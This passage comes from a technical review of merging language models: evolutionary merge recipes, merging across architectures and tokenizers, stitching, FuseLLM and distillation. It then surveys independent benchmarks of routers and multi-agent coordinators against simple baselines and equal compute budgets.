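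In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) ran this test on image classifiers. They found no barrier between two copies fine-tuned from the same trained network, but clear barriers between networks trained from random weights, even when both started from the same random weights. A shared starting point is therefore not enough; the models also need to share some training. The fine-tuned copies also stayed much closer together, ending up 178 units apart on clip-art images, compared with 822 for the networks trained from scratch.

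A likely reason is that early training settles which parts of the network do which job, and fine-tuning mostly adjusts those parts. Two networks trained separately may do the same job with different parts, so averaging them mixes unrelated weights. Models without a common ancestor need those parts matched before averaging, as *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) supports this explanation with its finding that longer shared training brought the barriers between fine-tuned copies of image networks close to zero.

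Language models with a common ancestor merge less reliably. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that text classifiers fine-tuned from the same ancestor could still have barriers between them if they had learned different rules for handling unfamiliar examples. A common ancestor makes a good merge likely, but developers still have to test the result.

### Akiba and colleagues' two searches

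By early 2024, hobbyists were producing many merged models, mostly choosing the source models and settings by intuition. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024) instead used CMA-ES, the algorithm whose separable version later trained TRINITY. They merged Shisa Gamma, a Japanese model, with two English mathematics models, WizardMath and Abel.

The first search is over mixing weights. It uses DARE and TIES together and adjusts two numbers per model, the λ and the share of the task vector to keep. That makes six numbers in all, few enough to use the full CMA-ES. For each candidate recipe, the system builds the merged model and tests it on 1,069 grade-school maths problems in Japanese. The recipe's fitness is the share of answers with both the correct final number and reasoning in Japanese. After 1,000 trials, or about 1.07 million answered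 problems, the search selects the recipe with the highest score. Akiba and colleagues also tried separate settings for different groups of layers but saw no notable improvement, which they attributed to the small dataset.

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers. The second search builds a new stack from the layers of two models, without changing their weights. Akiba and colleagues lined up the two models' combined 64 layers, repeated that sequence to make three copies, and used an evolutionary search to switch each of the 192 positions on or off, which allows about 6 × 10⁵⁷ stacks. A layer tends to work badly when its input comes from a layer that didn't precede it in its original model, so the search also learns a factor for scaling the input wherever this happens. The search ran for 100 rounds with 128 candidates in each.

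The two searches can also work in sequence, with the mixed model from the first as an ingredient in the second.

### The Japanese mathematics model

The final test used 250 other problems, also in Japanese. The last column is an average over nine tests of general Japanese ability:

| Model | Size | Japanese maths | General Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shisa Gamma (Japanese) | 7B | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| WizardMath | 7B | 18.4 | 60.1 |
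| Abel (mathematics) | 7B | 30.0 | 56.5 |
| TIES, standard settings | 7B | 4.4 | 63.7 |
| DARE with TIES, standard settings | 7B | 35.2 | 66.3 |
| Best fine-tuned single model | 7B | 43.2 | 55.9 |
| Evolved mixing weights | 7B | 52.0 | 70.5 |
| Evolved layer order | 10B | 36.4 | 53.2 |
| Both searches | 10B | 55.2 | 66.2 |

The best evidence for evolutionary search is the comparison with DARE and TIES at standard settings. The source models and the merging method were the same, and searching for better settings added 16.8 points. A poor merge can do worse than all three of its source models, as TIES alone did at standard settings.

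The weight-mixing search was also more useful than the layer search. Adding the layer search gained 3.2 points, or eight problems out of 250, but the general Japanese score fell by 4.3 points. The model also grew from about seven to ten billion weights, so each token takes roughly 40 percent more computation, though a query still needs only one call to one model.

Merging made part of WizardMath's existing mathematical skill usable in Japanese. WizardMath scores 83.2 percent on the English benchmark from which the Japanese problems come. Some of its low score in Japanese must be due to the language rule, since Akiba and colleagues found cases in which a mathematics model reasoned correctly but in English. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the result as a capability that neither kind of parent had, which is true of solving maths problems in Japanese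 but not of the mathematical skill itself.

The comparison with fine-tuning is uneven. Both methods used the same 1,069 problems, but fine-tuning went through them three times and evolution a thousand times. Fine-tuning also started from one model, while the merge combined three. Training one model on all the data used to train the three source models would have been a fairer test. Akiba and colleagues couldn't run it because much of that data is not public, which is also a good practical reason to merge models.

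The winning recipe's λs added up to nearly 2, so it amplified the task vectors rather than averaging them. It also kept the largest share of changes from the Japanese model, whose ancestor had been further trained on 100 billion tokens of Japanese text. This fits Yu and colleagues' finding that DARE damages models with large changes.

Two further tests suggest the method is fairly robust. Adding four irrelevant models, such as a German one and a biomedical one, lowered the maths score only from 50.0 to 48.4, though adding eight lowered it to 40.8. An evolved merge of two 13-billion-weight models, which scored 13.2 and 8.0 on their own, scored 31.2.

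These models are now mainly of historical interest. The best of them beat GPT-3.5, which scored 50.4, but GPT-4 already scored 78.8. The method outlasted them, and MergeKit, a popular merging toolkit, later added it. The 2026 survey reports that Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier trials to predict promising settings, finds comparable mixing weights with far fewer trials. It works poorly for choosing layers.

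### Larger models and more specialists

Larger models are easier to merge. He, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *MergeBench*, fine-tuned Llama and Gemma models separately for mathematics, coding, languages, safety and following instructions, then merged the five specialists with eight methods. They divided the merged model's score on each task by the score of the specialist for that task. The best methods kept about 80 percent of the specialists' performance in models with two or three billion weights, and over 90 percent in models with eight or nine billion.

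More shared training helps too. In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024) merged versions of Google's PaLM-2 with up to 64 billion weights. With the 8-billion-weight model, merging eight specialists instead of two cut the share of performance kept from 66 to 39 percent. When the specialists came from a version already trained to follow instructions, the share fell only from 91 to 86 percent. A study by He and colleagues found the same advantage in other models. They suggest that the longer shared training keeps specialists closer together.

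Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, fitted a formula to 10,866 merged models of between 0.5 and 72 billion weights, made from specialists in nine areas of mathematics, science and code. If N is the model's size and k the number of specialists, the average prediction error is

floor(N) + A(N) / (k + b)

where b is a small constant. The floor falls as models grow, and the second term shrinks as specialists join. In the measurements, five specialists brought about 85 percent of the improvement available from nine, and six brought 90 percent. At 32 billion weights and eight specialists, the four merging methods differed by no more than about 2 percent, so a plain average may be enough for large models.

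This is compatible with the PaLM-2 result, in which more specialists meant worse performance, because the two measure different things. Yadav and colleagues compared each merge with the right specialist for every task, while Wang and colleagues averaged over randomly chosen sets of specialists. With equal weights, a larger random set doesn't on average move the model further in any direction. It only makes the result depend less on which specialists were chosen, and that variation shrinks in proportion to 1/k, which is where the formula comes from. A developer who knows which specialists the task needs has no reason to add others on the basis of this curve. *Why Do More Experts Fail?* (2025) also argues that there is a limit, with a proof that each added model helps less and that further ones eventually bring no significant improvement.

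Merging whatever models are available works much less well. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, took four open-weight models and twelve published fine-tuned versions of each, many with overlapping purposes. They merged random subsets and tested the merged models on 16 benchmarks. Adding task vectors was the only one of six methods that reliably helped, and the average gain was generally under one percent. TIES stayed close to the base model, partly because Hitit and colleagues multiplied its combined change by only 0.1. Akiba and colleagues' much larger gain came from merging models with clearly different skills and using a search aimed at one task.

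Better specialist models don't always produce a better merged model. In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025), training language specialists for 2,048 steps instead of 256 raised their average score from 78.2 to 81.9 percent, but lowered the merged model's score by at least 2.4 points with every merging method. Stopping training early may therefore be better when the specialists will be merged.

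Developers may soon be able to predict some merge failures. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the task vectors to estimate the damage before merging. In its model, the damage grows in proportion to λ and to the square root of the interference between task vectors. Halving λ would therefore offset a fourfold increase in interference, but it would also add less of each skill.

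### Merging in released models

Companies mainly use merging to combine versions of a model that they trained themselves. Meta averaged Llama 3 models trained with different settings, similar to a model soup. Cohere built Command A, its model for businesses, by merging separately trained specialists. According to *Command A* (2025), the company used plain weighted averages and found no significant improvement from more complex methods. Giving a specialist more weight usually improved the merged model's performance in that specialist's field, but the losses in other fields were much harder to predict, so the team adjusted the weights by hand and then tried many small variations.

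*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a more recent company model made from three specialists, one for following instructions, one for calling software functions and one for general requests. The team trained each specialist separately with GRPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm also used to train the Conductor. They merged the first two, then merged the result with the third, using SLERP, which interpolates between two sets of weights along an arc instead of a straight line. They chose the proportions by grid search. Further training after the merge produced no net improvement, so they dropped it.

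Separate training also lets each team use the training method that suits its task. A company can replace one specialist without retraining the others, although it then has to find new mixing weights.

### Merging and joint training

The main alternative is to train one model on all the tasks together. In the 2023 TIES experiments, the small language model T5-Base scored 83.6 percent after joint training. Its specialists averaged 82.8 percent, but the best merge of them scored only 73.9 percent. The gap has narrowed as models have grown, but He and colleagues still found joint training generally stronger on the tasks it covered, especially when those tasks didn't conflict and the developer could balance the data.

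Merged models tend to do better outside those tasks. In tests by He and colleagues, they kept more of the base model's general knowledge, probably because small λs and trimming keep them close to the base model. In the PaLM-2 experiments, merges of more than six specialists beat joint training on unfamiliar tasks, provided the models were large and had already learned to follow instructions.

Wang and colleagues report that merging approaches the performance of joint training with a negligible amount of computing. That holds if someone else has already trained the specialists. If a developer has to train them, He and colleagues point out, the total computing is comparable to that of one joint training run. Testing adds to the total, and trying out settings for TIES or DARE can take longer than the merge itself.

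## Merging across different architectures and closed APIs

Merging models with a common ancestor works because each weight in one model has a counterpart in the others. Between two arbitrary models, up to four things can prevent this:

- **Access:** A closed model's API returns text, so outsiders have no weights to average.
- **Shape:** Models differ in the number and width of their layers and, in mixture-of-experts models, in the number of experts. Many weights in one model then have no counterpart in the other.
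- **Tokenizer:** A tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens, and different developers' tokenizers split the same text into different pieces.
- **Order:** Two models with the same architecture may store the same function in a different order if they trained separately.

The order problem is the least obvious of these, but a network with two hidden units is enough to prove it.

### The same function in a different order

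The network takes one number, x. Its hidden units multiply x by 1 and by −1, and each then applies ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The output weights are also 1 and −1, so the network computes

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

The output always equals x. For example, if x is 3, this gives 3 − 0 = 3, and if x is −3, it gives 0 − 3 = −3.

Now swap the two units together with their output weights. The sum contains the same two terms in a different order, so the function doesn't change. But averaging the two versions weight by weight leaves nothing:

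| Version | Hidden weights | Output weights | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | x |
| Units swapped | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | x |
| Average | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The two networks behave identically, but there is a barrier between them. A mixture with a share t of the swapped version computes (1 − 2t)²x, which is a quarter of the right answer at t = 0.25 and zero at t = 0.5.

Real networks have far more such versions. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) puts the number at about 10³⁴⁹⁸ for a small network with three layers of 512 units. The experts in a mixture-of-experts layer can also be reordered, as long as the gate's scores for them are reordered in the same way.

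### Git Re-Basin

Git Re-Basin reorders one network's units to bring its weights as close as possible to the other's, then averages the two sets of weights. In the two-unit example, it would swap the units back, and the averaged network would compute x exactly.

Finding the best order for the neurons in a single layer is like assigning people to jobs, and fast exact algorithms exist. But reordering one layer also rearranges the inputs to the next, so the layers can't be handled independently. Ainsworth and colleagues proved that finding the best order for a network with more than two layers is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Their main method improves one layer at a time while holding the others fixed, and repeats until nothing changes. It takes seconds to a few minutes and needs no data.

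They tested it on image classifiers with identical architectures, trained separately from different random weights. The barrier disappeared on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it disappeared only for very wide networks. On the larger ImageNet set, it shrank by 67 percent. They also merged two networks trained on different mixes of CIFAR-100 images. On the combined data, the merged network had a lower loss, the measure of error that training minimises, than either original network, but it wasn't more accurate.

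These failures don't prove that no good order exists, because nobody could check every order. Reordering also may not be enough. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* points out that transformers, the architecture of most language models, have rotation symmetries as well. In basic attention, the network compares two lists of numbers by multiplying matching entries and adding the products. Rotating both lists by the same angle doesn't change that sum, but reordering can't undo a rotation of, say, 30 degrees.

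Git Re-Basin merges more than two networks by aligning each in turn with the average of the others, but that average may itself be a bad network, as in the two-unit example. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) proposes merging in pairs instead, so eight networks become four, then two, then one. This takes more computing but avoids aligning any network with an untested average.

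### Models of different sizes

Making the shapes of two models match is fairly easy. In *Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging*, Fan, Hou and colleagues (2026) enlarged Qwen2.5-14B to the shape of Qwen2.5-32B. They copied its weights into the larger tables, filled the new entries with zeros, and set the extra layers to pass their input on unchanged. The enlarged model scored 88.0 percent on GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths, compared with 87.8 percent for the original.

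They then averaged it with the real 32B model in different proportions:

| Share of the 32B model | GSM8K score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 88.0 |
| 10% | 80.6 |
| 20% | 7.8 |
| 50% | 1.2 |
| 70% | 45.0 |
| 80% | 86.0 |
| 90% | 90.5 |
| 100% | 90.1 |

An equal mixture of two good models therefore answered almost nothing correctly, even though both came from the same developer. Each weight now had a counterpart in the same position in the other model, but the two evidently served different functions.

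Mixing in a small share of another model sometimes helped. The best merged model was 98 percent the 32B model and averaged 74.8 percent over 16 benchmarks, against 74.2 percent for the 32B model alone. Fan and colleagues give 75.25 percent as their main result, but they chose the best of four mixtures separately for each benchmark, so no single model achieved that average.

They also cut the 32B model down to the shape of Qwen2.5-3B and mixed a few percent of it into the smaller model. The best mixture raised the 3B model's average from 54.6 to 55.5 percent. On GSM8K, mixing in 2 percent raised the score from 65.7 to 70.3, but random noise of similar size raised it to 68.1, so about half of the gain may not have come from the larger model's knowledge. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, noise accounted for only 1.4 of the 8.3 points gained, so the merge probably does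 transfer something from the larger model.

### Matching units by what they do

Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Transport and Merge*, merge models from different families by comparing how their units respond to the same texts. The method has four steps:

1. Run both models on about 2,000 texts and record each unit's activity.
2. Measure how strongly the activity of every unit in the target model correlates with that of every unit in the source.
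3. Use optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to match two sets, to express each target unit as a weighted mixture of source units. Do the same for whole layers.
4. Use these mixtures to convert the source's weights to the target's shape, and blend a small share of them into the target's most active units.

Git Re-Basin pairs each unit in one model with exactly one unit in the other, so the layers it matches must have the same number of units. Optimal transport can draw on several source units for each target unit, so it can match a target layer with a source layer twice as wide.

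The targets were small models with one billion weights. Merging a Malay model with Llama 3 8B raised its average over five subject areas from 41.7 to 44.5 percent, and further training raised it to 46.5. Merging a Llama finance model with Qwen2.5-7B, from another model family, raised its average on three tests from 32 to 34 percent, and training raised it to 35. A medical model gained nothing from the merge alone and 1.6 points after training. On a Cantonese test, the score rose from 25.3 to 27.4 percent, where guessing among four options would give 25.

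The size of the source model hardly mattered. After further training, the Malay model scored 45.9 percent with a 1B source and 46.9 percent with a 32B source, so most of the improvement didn't require a larger model's knowledge. Cui and colleagues report that their method beat ordinary fine-tuning in every domain they tested, so the extra training doesn't fully explain the improvement either. The best results came from blending in only about 5 to 15 percent of the source, which is consistent with the collapse of the equal Qwen mixtures.

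### Stitching layers together

Stitching runs the first layers of model A, converts the resulting hidden state with a small trained adapter, and passes it to the later layers of model B, without averaging any weights. Akiba and colleagues' layer search did something similar, but its source models had a common ancestor, so rescaling the hidden states was enough.

Without that advantage, joined models usually lose some ability. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) found that a linear adapter between two models of the same family couldn't recover the second model's full performance. Performance also depends on where the models are joined. *KLAS* (2026) joined Llama 3.2 1B to Llama 3.2 3B at layers whose next-token predictions were most alike. On TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, the resulting 1.4B model scored 0.593 for word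 overlap with reference answers, compared with 0.576 for a 1.6B model joined according to layer count alone.

Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *NinaXander*, joined Pythia, a transformer with 6.9 billion weights, to RWKV, a model with a very different architecture. RWKV has about seven billion weights and keeps a fixed-size memory of earlier text instead of storing data for every token. They trained an adapter to translate each model's hidden states into a shared space and back, restoring the original states accurately and giving both models similar shared states at the same token. A single adapter covers all 32 layers, so the models can be joined at different points without retraining it.

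The stitched models produced grammatical text and could answer multiple-choice questions, but none matched Pythia's accuracy. Their predictions of Wikipedia text, which was unlike the adapter's training data, were much worse. The version with five Pythia layers and 27 RWKV layers stored 84.4 percent less data per token than Pythia and was about as accurate as RWKV. The storage saving is a weak argument for using this version, since RWKV alone doesn't need to store that data.

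The conditions were also unusually favourable, because Kotama and colleagues deliberately chose models with the same tokenizer, number of layers and hidden-state length. Stitching can combine different architectures, but the evidence so far gives little reason to prefer the stitched model to the better of the two originals. Stitching also requires access to the models' layers or hidden states, as Sakana AI notes in Fugu's technical report, so it doesn't help with closed models.

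### Replacing a tokenizer

A language model stores a row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. Row 1,000 might represent "the" in one model and "ing" in another, so averaging the two models' rows in order would mix the numbers for unrelated tokens.

A tokenizer transplant rebuilds one model's table for the other's vocabulary. If a token is in both vocabularies, its numbers are copied to its row in the new table. For a new token, the simplest method averages the rows of its pieces, so "unhappy" might start as the average of "un" and "happy". Better methods use a more carefully chosen mixture of rows, and further training can correct remaining errors. MergeKit includes a tool for tokenizer transplants.

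A tokenizer transplant makes the rows of the two models' embedding matrices correspond, which removes the tokenizer problem. But the columns still follow each model's own internal order, so averaging two separately trained models remains unsafe.

Other methods don't need a transplant. In *Transport and Merge*, the merged model keeps the target's tokenizer. The method compares the two models using one record of activity per text rather than one per token, so they don't have to split the text in the same places.

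### Training on other models' probabilities

FuseLLM, which Fanqi Wan and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains one target model to reproduce the output probabilities of several source models. At each point in a text, a source gives every possible next token a probability. FuseLLM lines up these probabilities across the models' tokenizers, combines them, and trains the target to minimise

−(sum over tokens of combined probability × ln(target's probability))

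alongside ordinary training on the text. After "The capital of Australia is", a source might give "Canberra" 80 percent and "Sydney" 15 percent. The text itself supplies only one correct continuation, so the probabilities carry more information.

Because the method never averages weights, the models can differ in shape and internal order. Their tokenizers still matter, because if one model splits "unbelievable" into two tokens and another into three, their predictions refer to different pieces of the word.

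Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?*, compared FuseLLM with their own method, HeteroFusion. HeteroFusion works on adapters of a different kind from those used in stitching: small sets of extra weights that specialise a model for a task. It matches parts of the models by their role and trains a network to predict how the target's adapter should change, given the sources' adapters. The target was Llama 3.1 8B, and the source specialists used Qwen2.5-7B. The six tasks required finding names, relations or types of things in a text. F1 combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of correct items found:

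| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| FuseLLM | 63.2 |
| Llama trained directly on the same small sample | 67.6 |
| HeteroFusion | 71.4 |
| Separate Llama specialist for each task | 78.4 |
| Separate Qwen specialist for each task | 84.4 |

HeteroFusion scored 3.8 points higher than direct training. This is its most informative lead, because both methods learned from 300 examples per task. The lead seems fairly robust, since HeteroFusion's average stayed between 69.4 and 71.4 when its two main settings were varied. With source models from both Qwen and Mistral, HeteroFusion scored 71.3 and FuseLLM scored 60.3.

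FuseLLM did worse than direct training here, so information from other models can be less useful than a few hundred good examples. The result may depend on the task, since FuseLLM scored 81.4 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, close to HeteroFusion's 82.6.

Some APIs return probabilities for the most likely tokens, which can be used to combine the predictions of several models. In *Orchestrating LLMs with Different Personalizations*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 160 million parameters to set the weight given to each of several larger models at every token. If two models give a token probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, and their weights are 0.75 and 0.25, the combined probability is 0.5. This doesn't require access to the models' parameters, but every model has to run for every token, so it lacks merging's main advantage of running only one model. The larger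 models in the tests were all versions of Tulu-7B with the same tokenizer, and the method can't use an API that returns only text.

### Learning from text alone

Ordinary distillation needs only text. A developer prompts a strong model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, to imitate its answers. The student uses its own tokenizer, so the two vocabularies don't have to match. Sampling many answers to each prompt trains the student, on average, towards the teacher's full probabilities, but with more noise than training on those probabilities directly.

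DeepSeek used this process to make one of TRINITY's workers, a 32-billion-weight version of R1. It trained a Qwen model on about 800,000 examples prepared with the full R1, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights. The smaller model solved 72.6 percent of the problems in the AIME 2024 mathematics contest, compared with 79.8 percent for the full R1. No current merging method has transferred this much ability between models with such different architectures.

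Distillation also works on closed models. Both of NinaXander's source models were trained on data that included users' conversations with ChatGPT, and Pythia's training data also included GPT-4's answers to a set of instructions. In this limited sense, the two open-weight models had already acquired some of a closed model's behaviour.

But distillation is training, not merging, so the developer has to pay for the teacher's answers, choose prompts that cover the desired skills, and train the student. The student also learns any mistakes in those answers.

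A provider can also forbid distillation. In 2025, OpenAI's terms barred customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, and Anthropic's commercial terms had a similar rule. DeepSeek's licence for R1 explicitly allows distillation. Terms change and may differ between products, so a developer has to check the ones that apply to its own account. Some providers also show only a summary of a model's reasoning, which gives a student model less to imitate.

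### Access and technical limits

A model's owner could remove the access barriers by publishing the weights and dropping the contractual ban on distillation. Differences in shape, tokenizer and order are technical problems that would remain even if every company published its models. Anyone can download Qwen and Llama, for example, but nobody has a reliable way to average them into a model that keeps the full strengths of each.

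Padding with zeros can make shapes match with almost no loss, and a transplant can make vocabularies match. It is much harder to find which parts of two separately trained language models do the same job, and current methods work best when one model supplies nearly all of the weights. A coordinator avoids all three technical problems but still needs each owner's permission to use the API.

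## Tests against simple rules and equal budgets

Most of the scores so far come from the coordinators' own developers, who also chose the workers, the questions and the competing systems. Mai and colleagues appraised comparisons among multi-agent systems and rated 48 percent of them as at high risk of bias. Only a quarter of the empirical papers in their review reported how much results varied between runs. Independent tests can compare a coordinator with a simple rule for picking the worker and with one good model given the same budget.

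### Routers on a shared pool

*RouterBench* (Hu, Bieker and colleagues, 2024) made the first kind of test affordable by publishing more than 405,000 recorded results from 11 models, all now obsolete. A researcher can test a router by looking up how each model did instead of paying for new answers.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, built a newer version with two pools. One has 20 open-weight models of about seven to nine billion weights, tested on 15 benchmarks. The other has 13 much stronger models from 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, tested on ten. The trained routers learned from 70 percent of the questions and took their test on the rest. These are average scores:

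| Policy | Small models | Strong models |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 48.8 | 53.5 |
| Best single worker | 68.0 (Qwen3-8B) | 66.0 (GPT-5) |
| RouterDC | 61.3 | – |
| FrugalGPT | – | 59.7 |
| RouteLLM | – | 67.7 |
| GraphRouter | 70.3 | 67.8 |
| Avengers / Avengers-Pro | 71.9 | 68.6 |
| Best worker for each benchmark | 73.1 | 69.2 |
| Per-question best | 91.6 | 85.7 |

The winner, Avengers, is also one of the simplest. It sorts the training questions into 64 clusters by similarity and records how often each worker succeeds in each cluster. A new question goes to the best worker for its cluster. The Pro version, which also takes cost into account, beat GPT-5 by 2.6 points while costing 6 percent more. At another setting, it matched GPT-5 while costing 31.7 percent less. Li and colleagues picked the second setting after seeing the test scores, so an operator might not find it in advance.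 Several of them also developed Avengers, so its first place isn't an independent result.

Most of Avengers-Pro's 2.6-point gain came from the obvious choice to use Claude Sonnet 4 instead of GPT-5 for the software-engineering tasks in SWE-Bench. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 35.3 percent of those tasks, while GPT-5 solved only 16.7 percent. Avengers-Pro scored 35.2 percent, which accounts for 1.9 of the 2.6 points. No router in the table beat picking the best worker for each benchmark in hindsight.

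OpenRouter's commercial router did far worse. It averaged 49.7 percent on the nine benchmarks it could be tested on, against 65.6 percent for GPT-5, which was in its pool, and it cost only 23 percent less. The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenRouter, because the trained routers were trained on questions from the same benchmarks and its router was not.

### Routers as their developers built them

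Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RouterArena*, tested 12 routers without retraining them for the test. They used 8,400 questions from 23 datasets, covering 44 subject categories based on the Dewey system that libraries use. Each router kept its own pool, so a high score may reflect good workers rather than good routing. The table therefore sets seven of the routers beside the best worker in each one's pool, using the paper's scores for single models:

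| Router | Accuracy | Cost per 1,000 questions | Best worker in its pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Model Router | 68.1% | $0.54 | 74.0% (GPT-5) |
| CARROT | 67.2% | $2.06 | 67.7% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| MIRT-BERT | 66.9% | $0.15 | 66.9% (DeepSeek Chat) |
| Small neural network | 61.6% | $4.83 | 61.9% (GPT-4) |
| Nearest neighbours | 58.7% | $4.27 | 61.9% (GPT-4) |
| GraphRouter | 57.0% | $0.34 | 60.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |
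| RouteLLM | 47.0% | $0.27 | 66.4% (GPT-4o) |

None of the seven routers was more accurate than its best worker, but some cost less. Microsoft's Azure router cost 96 percent less than GPT-5 and scored about six points lower. CARROT cost roughly 35 percent less than its best worker, with almost no loss of accuracy. Not Diamond, another commercial router, scored 68.0 percent, which matched Azure's score within rounding error, but it cost 17 times as much.

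RouterArena also lists GPT-5 as a router, with a score of 74.0 percent at a cost of $14.02. This entry probably tested the GPT-5 model alone rather than ChatGPT's model switcher, because the average price works out to $10 per million output tokens, which was GPT-5's list price, and GPT-5 has the same score in the paper's list of single models.

RouteLLM's score of 47.0 percent is the same as its weak worker, Mixtral, scored alone, so it seems to have sent nearly every question to Mixtral. Another table in the paper lists 62.2 percent for RouteLLM, presumably from a different setting. RouteLLM ranked first for low cost and for making the same choice when a question is reworded, but a router that always picks one cheap worker would do very well on both measures. In the tests by Li and colleagues, where RouteLLM had trained on similar questions, it beat GPT-5 by 1.7 points and cost 11 percent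 less. That fits the RouteLLM team's finding that a router needs training data resembling the questions it will face.

### Looking up similar questions

The nearest-neighbour router in the table needs no training. It turns a new question into a list of numbers, finds the most similar questions in a store of past results, and averages each worker's scores on them. Suppose that on the 100 most similar questions, worker A succeeded 72 times at three cents per question, and worker B 66 times at one cent. The router sends the question to A if only accuracy matters, but to B if the operator sets λ above 3 per dollar.

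Li (2025), in *Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing*, compared nearest-neighbour routing with trained routers on ten text benchmarks, using the area under a curve of score against cost, where higher is better. Plain linear regression did best, at 53.1. Nearest neighbours scored 52.7, a graph network 51.8, a small neural network 51.7, an attention-based network 50.2 and random choice 40.4. These results favour simple methods in general more than nearest neighbours in particular. Nearest neighbours was also about 13 times faster than the graph network.

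Li attributes this to locality, arguing that if similar questions suit similar workers, a lookup already contains most of what a network could learn. On two benchmarks, the more two questions differed, the less the workers' rankings on them agreed, with correlations of −0.82 and −0.88. A developer can run the same check before choosing a method. Li concedes that trained routers may do better on rare questions with few close neighbours, or when workers' abilities change quickly.

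A larger test gave mostly similar results. In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu and colleagues gave 21 methods the same data, and nearest neighbours averaged 76.95 percent over five benchmarks, just behind the leader's 77.01. EquiRouter, the tie-breaking router from Lai and colleagues, scored 76.79, and RouterDC scored 73.84. Good routers often chose different workers, on up to 70 percent of questions for some pairs, yet scored about the same because each router answered about as many questions correctly that the other missed. They had mostly learned which workers are strong overall. Questions that only a few workers could answer made up a minority of every benchmark but caused 53 to 81 percent of the gap between the routers' scores and the score from choosing the best worker for each question.

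More training did little to change this. With 13 times as many questions, a larger text encoder and full fine-tuning, eight trained routers improved by 1.24 points on average, to 69.38 percent. Nearest neighbours also reached 69.38 percent with the same extra data and larger encoder, but without fine-tuning.

Nearest neighbours did worse than another method in two tests. On RouterBench, with a moderate weight on cost, it scored 56.0 on a combined measure of accuracy and cost, while a clustering method scored 57.9. In RouterArena, where the questions were new to both methods, it came three points behind the small neural network with the same pool and training data. A developer should probably still start with a lookup or a regression, and switch to something more complex only if it performs better on the developer's own traffic.

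### Seven coin flips

In all these tests, the per-question best scores far above the best router, but part of that gap is luck. Suppose seven workers each answer by flipping a fair coin, so each is right half the time. The chance that all seven are wrong is (1/2)⁷, or 1 in 128, so at least one is right on 99.2 percent of the questions. Yet no router can expect to score more than 50 percent, because nothing in a question predicts which worker will guess correctly.

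Lucky guesses can inflate the share of questions that at least one model answers correctly, especially on multiple-choice tests. In *LLMRouterBench*, at least one of the 20 small models was right on 97 percent of GPQA Diamond questions, although the best single model scored only 59 percent. Twenty models guessing at random among four options would reach 99.7 percent on average.

The remedy is to ask each worker the same question many times and replace its single mark with a success rate. The true ceiling for a router is then

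average over questions of (the highest success rate of any worker on that question)

For the coins this is 50 percent. But a developer has to estimate the success rates from a limited number of answers, and picking the highest estimate favours whichever worker got lucky. These are the ceilings that different methods would report for the seven coins:

| Method | Reported ceiling |
|---|---|
| One answer per worker | 99.2% |
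| Majority of ten answers, with ties counted as wrong | 96.4% |
| Highest success rate over ten answers | 71.0% |
| Highest success rate over 100 answers | about 57% |
| Pick the worker on one set of answers, score it on another | 50% |

The last method works because the second set of answers is unaffected by luck in the first. Its estimate can be slightly too low when a small first set leads to choosing the wrong worker.

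Lu and colleagues used the majority method, collecting ten answers from each of nine workers on 5,000 questions. The per-question best fell only from 82.7 to 81.7 percent, while the best router scored 68.4 percent. They conclude that noise isn't the main cause of the gap. That conclusion may need some caution because, as with the coins, a majority vote removes very little of the luck when workers are right about half the time. But real models are much more consistent than coins on many questions, so a good part of the gap is probably real. Splitting the same ten answers into two sets of five would give a better estimate of how much of it is real.

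### One model with the same budget

A coordinator that makes several calls may do better simply because it uses more computation. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning Under Equal Thinking*, Tran and Kiela (2026) held equal the number of tokens spent on reasoning before answering. They compared a single model call with five ways of dividing the work among several copies of the model, including a sequence of steps, a debate and a panel with a judge. The questions required combining several facts, and the models were Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-weight version of DeepSeek R1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro.

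With 100 thinking tokens, too few for useful reasoning, the single call averaged 29.0 percent and the debate 37.0. With 500, the single call averaged 39.0 percent, the debate 38.0 and the step-by-step sequence 37.6. Tran and Kiela report that at every budget above the lowest, the single call was either the best system or statistically indistinguishable from the best. The least convincing case is Gemini 2.5 Pro on FRAMES, where at 500 tokens the single call scored 60.0 percent and both the sequence and the debate scored 66.0. Tran and Kiela suspect that Gemini doesn't keep to its token limit and that several calls produce more reasoning than one, so the systems may not have had equal budgets in this test.

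They also give a theoretical reason. Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single agent has read and worked out, and M the messages that agents would pass on instead. The messages are computed from C, so

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)

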